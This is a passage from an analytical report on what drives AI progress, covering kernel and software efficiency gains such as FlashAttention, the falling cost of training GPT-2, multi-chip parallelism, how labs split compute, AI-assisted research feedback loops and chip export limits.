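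An open tool can improve everyone's products and still leave a start-up with less funding. Investors pay for an advantage over rivals, and a tool that rivals can also download gives little advantage once it is common. A fall or rise in start-up funding therefore doesn't show whether open tools sped up technical work.

### Why frontier capability is hard to test

None of these studies measures the capabilities of frontier models, and no causal study from 2025 or 2026 was found that measures how open frameworks affect them. Habibi knew of no earlier causal study of even the broader question of whether open-source software increases research activity. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes specific studies of the economic impact of advanced open models as limited, and relies instead on estimates for open-source software and open science in general. Yue (2024) lists two working papers on more closely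 related subjects, one on PyTorch's change of governance and one on corporate involvement in AI research.

A direct test would give comparable research teams the same chips but different software, then measure how much training compute each team's models needed to reach a given capability. It would have to run for months, because a framework may help mainly by letting a team try more ideas. It would also need many teams, since a single lucky idea could outweigh the effect of the software. Using small models would make the test affordable, but the results might not hold for large models, where coordinating thousands of chips is a much bigger part of what the software does.

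## How much has better software got out of the same chips?

On a given chip, better software often makes a single operation two or three times as fast. The effect on a whole training run is harder to isolate. The cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell almost 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026. Running the same arithmetic faster probably accounts for a factor of 4 or 5, and the rest came mostly from methods that need fewer FLOP, along with cheaper chips.

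### Why chips wait for memory

An accelerator stores a model's numbers in its main memory and must move them to its arithmetic units before using them. For the H100, Nvidia lists a memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes a second and a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the arithmetic figure is the speed "with sparsity", which applies only if half the numbers in a table are zeros in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so its peak is half as high, about 989 trillion.

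989 trillion FLOP per second / 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

The chip can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle.

Multiplying two large tables easily clears this bar. If each has 8,192 rows and columns, the chip does about 2,700 FLOP for every byte it moves, because it uses each number thousands of times. Adding the same two tables takes only one FLOP for every six bytes moved, so the chip spends nearly all its time moving data.

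Fused kernels reduce this traffic. Suppose a model takes a table of a billion 16-bit numbers, scales each one, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Three separate kernels would each read 2 GB and write 2 GB, taking about 3.6 milliseconds in total. One fused kernel does all three steps with a single read and a single write, so it takes 1.2 milliseconds, a third of the time. PyTorch's compiler can fuse simple sequences like this automatically.

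### FlashAttention

Attention is harder to fuse. For each token in a text, it scores how relevant every token is. The softmax function then turns that token's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The output for each token is a weighted average of values the model has computed for the tokens.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, the scores form a table with 8,192² = 67 million entries. At two bytes each, the entries take up 134 MB for one attention head, and a model has many heads in every layer. A straightforward program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to calculate the averages. On an H100, these four transfers take about 160 microseconds. The multiplications take about 35 microseconds at full speed, assuming a typical head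 that represents each token with 128 numbers.

FlashAttention is a kernel that avoids all four trips. It divides the table into tiles small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and never writes the whole table to main memory. Softmax requires the total of a complete row, but the kernel processes only one tile at a time, so it keeps running totals. It also subtracts the highest score so far from every score, because raising e to a large score would exceed the biggest number the chip can store. When it finds a higher score, it rescales the totals.

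For example, a row might have the scores 2, 0, 3 and 1 for tokens with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. With two scores per tile, the calculation goes as follows.

| Step | Highest score | Total of weights | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile (2, 0) | 2 | 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 | 10 + 2.71 = 12.71 |
| Rescale by e⁻¹ = 0.368 | 3 | 0.418 | 4.67 |
| Add second tile (3, 1) | 3 | 0.418 + 1.135 = 1.553 | 4.67 + 30 + 5.41 = 40.09 |

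The output is 40.09 / 1.553 = 25.8, the same as for the whole row at once.

*FlashAttention* (2022) reports that its method cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB in a test on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. The method used more FLOP than standard attention because it recalculates the scores in the backward pass instead of storing them, but it was still much faster, so FLOP alone is a poor measure of the improvement. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the speed-up over standard PyTorch attention at two to three times.

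The gain also depends on the chip. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, multiplies tables of numbers at up to 2,250 trillion FLOP a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But Nvidia did not speed up the units that calculate exponentials to the same degree, so softmax became a bottleneck. According to PyTorch's developers, the previous version of FlashAttention didn't run on the B200 because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it used. They also found it hard to make a compiler produce fast attention code for the chip, so they built on a new handwritten version.

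That version, *FlashAttention-4*, calculates some exponentials with ordinary arithmetic and skips unnecessary rescaling. It runs up to 2.4 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels, and up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. So part of what looks like a hardware improvement reaches users only after someone rewrites the software.

Further gains on the same chip have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes kernels that subtract a fixed number from the scores where possible, which makes rescaling unnecessary. These kernels beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average over 24 test cases. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token uses information only from earlier ones. For causal attention, the backward pass was 8.0%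 faster and the forward pass 1.5% slower.

### Lower precision

Numbers with fewer bits require less memory traffic, and a chip can multiply more of them at once. The H100's peak speed doubles when it goes from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. However, eight bits can encode only 256 different values, so numbers are rounded more coarsely. Training software limits the resulting errors by scaling each table to fit the available range and by keeping sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits.

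Using 8-bit arithmetic may speed up a whole training run far less than the doubled peak speed suggests. In February 2026 nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models, moved most of its large multiplications to 8 bits, and its training time fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91. Each step was faster but improved the model slightly less. The project also changed the model's size and the length of training, so the 4% saving can't be attributed to lower precision alone.

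### Measuring utilisation

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives utilisation, which reflects memory traffic, idle time and everything else that keeps a chip below its peak:

utilisation = FLOP the model needs / (number of chips × peak speed × time)

The utilisation figure doesn't count repeated work, such as the attention scores that FlashAttention recalculates. If it did, a program could raise its utilisation by doing pointless arithmetic.

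FlashAttention-4 reaches 1,605 trillion FLOP a second on a B200, or 71% of the peak. That is the best case for a single kernel, and a training run includes many slower operations. Before its switch to 8 bits, nanochat used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s:

4.33 × 10¹⁹ / (8 × 989 × 10¹² × 10,949) ≈ 50%

Measured against Nvidia's peak speed for sparse matrices, the same run would seem to reach only 25%. The choice of peak matters even more in estimates of how much software has improved.

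### The falling cost of GPT-2

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the cost at $43,000, based on 32 TPU devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Other estimates go up to about $50,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, has since trained models of similar ability for much less. In 2024 he reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*), and in January 2026 his nanochat run took 3.04 hours.

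| Year | Chips | Time | Cost | Training compute | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 hours | $43,000 | about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 11% |
| 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 | about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 40% |
| 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 50% |

The first two compute figures use a standard approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. OpenAI did not say how many passes it made through its training text. Ten passes would total about 100 billion tokens, while Karpathy needed only about 30 billion in 2024, using a better selection of web pages.

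To find software's share of the fall to 2024, one can divide out the other causes. A TPU v3 device offered 420 trillion FLOP a second for $8 an hour, and an H100 cost about $3.44 an hour to rent in 2024. With Nvidia's 1,979 trillion, the H100 gives about 11 times as much speed per dollar. Karpathy also used about a third of the FLOP. Starting from $50,000, these two factors bring the expected cost down to $1,515:

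50,000 / (11 × 3) ≈ 1,515, and 1,515 / 672 ≈ 2.25

Software would then have made training about 2.25 times as cheap. But 1,979 trillion is the speed with sparsity, which Karpathy's run could not use. With the correct 989 trillion, the hardware factor falls to 5.5:

50,000 / (5.5 × 3) ≈ 3,030, and 3,030 / 672 ≈ 4.5

Starting from $43,000 instead gives 3.9, so correcting one entry on a specification sheet roughly doubles software's apparent contribution. On these figures, software contributed almost as much to the saving as the newer chips, which Tom's Hardware calls the main reason for it.

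This remainder is essentially the rise in utilisation from 11% to 40%, and it is uncertain. If OpenAI went through its text 20 times, it used twice as many FLOP in the same week, so utilisation in 2019 would have been over 20% and the remainder would drop to about 2. Hardware may also explain some of the rise, since eight chips in one machine exchange results more easily than 32 separate devices.

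Frameworks account for only part of the rest. Karpathy's 2024 run used llm.c, a program written directly in C and CUDA without a framework. He started it after getting "stuck with some PyTorch things". But llm.c was only about 7% faster than PyTorch at the time, so a researcher could have had nearly the same speed without writing any CUDA. The fast kernels produced most of the gain, and PyTorch made them available to people who could not have written them.

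From 2024 to 2026 the type and number of chips stayed the same, which makes the comparison easier. Training became about eight times as fast. FLOP fell about sixfold and utilisation rose from 40% to 50%, a factor of 1.25. (The two runs also aimed at slightly different tests of GPT-2's ability.) Karpathy credits FlashAttention 3 and PyTorch's compiler, along with better data and a new optimiser, the rule that decides how far to shift each parameter. Over the whole period the cost fell by a factor of about 590:

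590 ≈ 6.3 (cheaper chips) × 21 (fewer FLOP) × 4.5 (higher utilisation)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, far more than the 21-fold fall in FLOP here. But training time also falls when chips or their utilisation improve, so it is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency unless both stay the same.

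### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, removes several of these uncertainties. Entrants use eight H100s to train a small model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on fixed data. They may change almost anything else, and the fastest run holds the record. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Karpathy's llm.c took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024. Entrants reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. In June 2026 Wang (2026) announced a record of 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as llm.c.

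Almost all of this progress came from doing less arithmetic. Gains that did not reduce FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. That factor is approximate because it relies on AI models' estimates of the FLOP used for each record, but even if it were 1.5, reductions in FLOP would account for most of the progress.

The speedrun started from a program that already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so it began after the period when utilisation could rise fastest. The GPT-2 runs show the same pattern, with gains of about 4x before 2024 and 1.25x afterwards. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that faster execution has recently added little at this scale, but it doesn't show how much faster execution added before.

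### Does faster software make larger models possible?

Companies still put a great deal of work into kernels, which would be odd if kernels were worth only 10%. One explanation is that kernels help more by allowing larger models and longer texts than by making a given model cheaper. A contest with a fixed small model can't measure that benefit.

The gains from better software are clearest in memory use. When a model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each trains on a text of 8,192 tokens, a standard program stores a table of attention weights for every head until the backward pass. Each table takes 134 MB, so together they fill about 52 GB of the H100's 80 GB. Doubling the length of the text quadruples this to 206 GB, which no longer fits. FlashAttention doesn't store these tables, so the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

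Even without FlashAttention, a program could fit the 16,384-token text by discarding each layer's tables and recalculating them one layer at a time in the backward pass, but training would be slower. Researchers could also have used approximate forms of attention, which ignore some of the scores. FlashAttention's advantage was that it gave exact results at a competitive speed. The argument that software makes training possible is stronger for models too large for one chip, since they can't run without software that divides them among many.

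### AI-written kernels

AI systems now write some of these kernels. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to modify existing programs. It runs and scores each new version, then modifies the best ones in the next round. This method suits kernels because a computer can check a kernel's output and measure its speed within seconds.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an important multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. Making one kernel much faster can thus shorten a training run only slightly, although 1% of Gemini's computing bill is still a lot of money. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster.

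Nvidia went further in March 2026 with a system that lets an agent decide what to read, change and test. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on attention for the B200 for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The best kernel reached 1,668 trillion FLOP a second, or 74% of the chip's peak. It was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, though in some tests the difference was within measurement noise. These speeds are for the forward pass only, and training spends more time on the backward pass.

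The agent gained much more on code that experts had worked on less. Its kernel for GatedDeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, was up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing public one. Results from AlphaEvolve's customers fit this pattern. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments firm Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the software company Schrödinger trained models of molecular forces about four times as fast. It doesn't give the original utilisation in either case, so there may have been many easy improvements to make.

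The most heavily used kernels have little room left to get faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. The January 2026 nanochat run was at 50%, so even perfect software could only have cut it from 3.04 hours to 1.52 on the same chips at the same precision. Reducing the FLOP a run needs has no such fixed limit, and agents have started working on that too. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents searched for better optimisers over two weeks and about 10,000 runs. The best result needed 2,930 training steps, against the human record of 2,990.

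AI-written kernels could still matter a good deal when a new chip comes out. Chen and colleagues say that FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN each took months of manual work on Blackwell, and Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cuts such work from weeks to days. If agents can do this without an expert's kernel to start from, companies will get full speed from new chips months earlier. Nvidia's experiment didn't test this, because its agent could consult FlashAttention-4's source code.

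## What do large corporate computing fleets make possible?

A large fleet lets a company train models that would take decades to train on a small group of chips. The company also needs the fleet for experiments, which at OpenAI used about nine times as much computing as the final training runs in 2024. Research therefore depends on both chips and researchers, and economists don't yet know how far one can replace the other.

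### Why a large model needs many chips

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for an H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Training it takes eight times as much memory in a common set-up that stores 16 bytes per parameter.

| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter in 16 bits, for fast arithmetic | 2 |
| Its derivative | 2 |
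| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| A running average of past derivatives | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |

The precise copy of each parameter preserves small updates. The 16-bit format most common in training can't distinguish 1 from 1.001, so a parameter stored only in that format would often stay unchanged after an update. The optimiser calculates each update from the two averages.

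70 billion × 16 bytes = 1.12 TB, and 1.12 TB / 80 GB = 14

The model thus needs at least fourteen chips before they load any text or store any intermediate results.

Training a large model in a reasonable time usually takes far more chips than fitting it in memory does. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a 405-billion-parameter model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, 81 H100s with 80 GB each could have held the model during training. At the 400 trillion FLOP per second that each chip achieved, they would have needed about 37 years. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and finished in a few months.

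### Dividing the work

In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different examples. Each copy calculates its own derivatives, and the copies then average them so that all make the same update. If one copy calculates a derivative of 4 for some parameter and another calculates 2, both use 3. The copies only have to communicate once per training step, but they exchange a derivative for every parameter, which comes to 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model.

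Simple data parallelism doesn't save memory, because each chip stores a full copy of the model. PyTorch includes a version that saves memory by keeping only a slice of the parameters on each chip and fetching the others just before they're used, but this adds traffic between chips.

Tensor parallelism divides a single matrix multiplication among chips. For example, to calculate 3 × 2 + 4 × 5, one chip can calculate 3 × 2 and another 4 × 5, and they then add the results, 6 and 20, to get 26. In a large model, the chips typically have to combine partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If the model has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, a text of 8,192 tokens produces a 134 MB table each time, or 43 GB in total.

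Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One group of chips might handle layers 1 to 20 and pass its results to the group with layers 21 to 40. This causes little traffic, but the later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive. To shorten the wait, the software cuts each batch into pieces and sends them through one after another. With p groups and m pieces, the basic method leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

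idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Four groups with a single piece are idle 75% of the time, and with twelve pieces only 20%.

If each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model processes 16 texts per step, the tables the chips have to exchange differ greatly in size.

| Method | What the chips exchange | Size per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Derivatives, once per step | 140 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per layer for each text | about 690 GB |
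| Pipeline parallelism | Results at each boundary between groups, forward and back for each text | about 4.3 GB per boundary |

These differences determine where each method is used in the data centre. Links between the eight chips in one of Meta's servers carried about 450 GB a second in each direction, nine times as much as the network between servers. Meta therefore used tensor parallelism only within a server. It split the model's layers among 16 servers, so each copy of the model used 128 chips, and it ran 128 copies in parallel.

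When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, so training ran about 1.9 times as fast. Some loss was unavoidable because Meta kept the batch size the same. Each copy of the model therefore had fewer texts to process between exchanges with the other copies, and fewer pieces to keep its pipeline full.

### Recovering from failures

A failed chip can stop the whole run, since the others are waiting for its results. Over 54 days, Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of them. The chips weren't especially unreliable, since at that rate a single chip would run for nearly six years between interruptions. A fleet of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour.

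The standard remedy for machine failures is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimiser's averages. After a failure, the software replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the latest checkpoint. If it saves once an hour, each failure loses half an hour of work on average. At Meta's failure rate, that would waste about 16% of the run. Saving every ten minutes would reduce the loss to about 3%, not counting the time spent saving and restarting.

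Meta kept its training run productive more than 90% of the time, and its staff had to make major interventions only three times. When thousands of chips stalled, a tool built into PyTorch helped them find the one responsible.

### How laboratories divide their fleets

Final training runs take up a small part of a fleet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to training that did not directly produce a released model, such as tests of new methods. The same paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These percentages exclude the chips that serve customers, so the share of OpenAI's whole fleet used for final runs was even smaller.

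An outsider who copies only the final run therefore pays a small part of the model's development cost. If a final run costs $100 million and the same ratio holds, the company has spent about $900 million more on working out what to run.

AI agents that write code and run experiments have become another large use of these fleets. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, but growth of that size means it started at 1% or less.

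OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use of agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day. By October the figure was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each consumed at least $23,000 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. This fourfold rise in two months is consistent with the growth rate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $2,400 a day, use would come to $600,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days. These figures are based on list prices, and OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. Part of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

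A company can move chips between uses quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, by its own count, the company had 59.2% fewer chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models, though the replacement work may have been less valuable than the work it displaced.

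### Can chips replace researchers?

If chips and researchers are substitutes, a laboratory short of one can make up for it with more of the other. If they are complements, the scarcer one limits the laboratory's progress. The difference matters more now that AI agents can do some of a researcher's work, because they could increase research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres.

Suppose labour L and experimental compute E both start at 1 and matter equally, and agents then raise L to 10 while E stays the same. The effect on total research effort depends almost entirely on how easily we assume labour can substitute for compute.

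| Assumption | Formula | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | (L + E) / 2 | 5.5 |
| Each can partly replace the other | √(L × E) | 3.2 |
| Neither can replace the other | the smaller of L and E | 1 |

Agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If agents used half of those chips, E would fall to 0.5, and the middle case would give 2.2 instead of 3.2.

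Nobody has yet established which assumption is closest to the truth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the main attempt compared how laboratories' use of labour and compute changed with their relative prices, and its results were "inconclusive". One unknown is whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a small test reliably predicts how a method will work in a large run, a clever researcher can get more out of the same chips by testing on a smaller scale. But if methods have to be tested at large scale, adding researchers only lengthens the wait for chips.

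Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

OpenAI has since surveyed its staff on a related question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that 101 people took part and that the trade was for three months of access. Respondents thus considered losing 30% of their compute about as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues.

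These answers allow a rough calculation. Assume that research effort is compute and headcount multiplied together, each raised to a power, and that the two powers add up to 1. The equal losses then imply powers of about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for headcount:

0.70^0.59 ≈ 0.60^0.41 ≈ 0.81

Without the agents, a team would therefore lose about 19% of its research effort, so having them raises effort by around 23%. That gain is far smaller than the multiples some engineers report for their own productivity. But the choice was hypothetical, the formula assumes partial substitution, and the two medians may come from people with quite different views.

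### A feedback loop in AI research

If better models speed up AI research, that research produces still better models, which speed it up further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about four weeks of progress.

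In the paper's model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the percentage by which methods eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient (an increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of A).

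Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. The remaining term, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, then has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. An increase of that size would improve methods just enough to add another point, and so on without end.

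The value of e comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.56 more, then another 0.32, and the total levels off near 2.3. The feedback loop would therefore more than double the effect of other improvements.

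The 9% average is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate" and research depends on chips as well as on productive engineers. But the return could have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the return over those points would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

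The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it varies considerably with r and the paper lists other estimates of how fast methods improve, including one of tenfold a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 0.6 | 25% |

With the tenfold estimate, even 9% would be enough. The last row shows the opposite possibility, that the recent boom in agents has made research effort grow much faster than the historical figures suggest. Comparing 9% with 15% helps illustrate what would have to be true, but it can't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

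In the model, chips still matter even if agents become excellent researchers. If experiments are a bottleneck, each further gain in capability adds less to research effort, so e falls and the loop weakens. More chips would relieve the bottleneck.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at how well agents do the work researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports that success varied widely by type of work, with 79% in monitoring training runs but 25% in writing the code that serves models.

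OpenAI warns that the rise can't be attributed to better models alone, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. A high success rate on tasks also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because the remaining work can become the bottleneck. In its September report, the company found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But it had also acquired many more chips, and it could not tell how much of the increase came from them.

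The people interviewed in November still criticised the agents' judgement. According to The Rundown AI, they said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from humans, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pre-training.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and where Cunningham also works, has measured progress at Anthropic more directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

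This is stronger evidence than counts of agents or experiments because it concerns the models the research produced. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A near-doubling could also occur with a loop below the threshold, since a return of 9% per point would eventually multiply growth by about 2.3.

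In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, a Taiwanese report on the same interview, adds that he thinks Google's own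 chips and data centres help keep the company competitive.

Both statements could be true. AI help might be keeping progress steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over the year. But the October statement deserves more weight for now because it rested on a measured trend, while neither account of the November interview gives a measurement of the speed-up.

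The amount of code that AI writes is weak evidence on this question. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes written largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

### Losing access to chips

A fleet's contribution is easier to see when a company loses part of it. Many Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad to avoid importing them. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

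Moonshot, one of those laboratories, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. It might put more into each release, which would make the slowdown smaller.

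The figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which a licence requirement may not cause. Moonshot could rent other chips or look for methods that need less compute. Later release dates may also be hard to interpret, because Chinese laboratories face a separate crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The first effects may also be hard to see from outside. If Moonshot divides its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, its experiments use about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, so it could keep the next final run at full size by cutting experiments. The next model might then appear on time, but later models would be weaker because the company had less chance to test the methods used to build them.

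## How much of frontier progress comes from scale and how much from better methods?

Larger training runs account for most of the improvement in frontier models up to early 2025. One detailed statistical estimate attributes 80–90% of those models' benchmark performance to training compute. Better methods have probably mattered more since then, because models that reason through a problem before answering perform far better with the same training compute. But no percentage can fully separate the two causes, since some of the most valuable methods help only in large training runs.

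### Measuring a method in compute

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same benefit. For example, if a model needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss with an old method and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP with a new one, the new method's gain is 3.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT define the gain from a new method as a function f(C) of the training compute C. The new method does as well with C / f(C) FLOP as the old method does with C. If f(C) is 3 for every run, the improvement is scale-independent. If it is 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 30 at 10²⁴, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a single figure for the gain means little without the size of the run.

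### Removing improvements one at a time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems, so their estimate did not show which improvements were responsible. To identify these improvements, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern network, replaced one component, such as the optimiser, with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

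Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together gave a factor of 7.9 over a typical network from before 2017. Multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly do the same job. Published estimates for three things the team did not test add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens:

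7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That is about 290 times less than 22,000. Some of the gap may be because the older estimate was too high. Companies with better methods may also train larger models, which makes it hard to separate the two effects in data on published systems. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that this bias could have inflated the older estimate about tenfold.

### Two improvements that grow with scale

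Most of the remaining gap could come from two scale-dependent improvements. The larger was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a Transformer uses attention to relate all the tokens to one another directly. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and almost every leading language model is now based on it.

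Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

In this formula, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Halving the removable part of the loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer (2 to the power 1/0.093) and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Each halving multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

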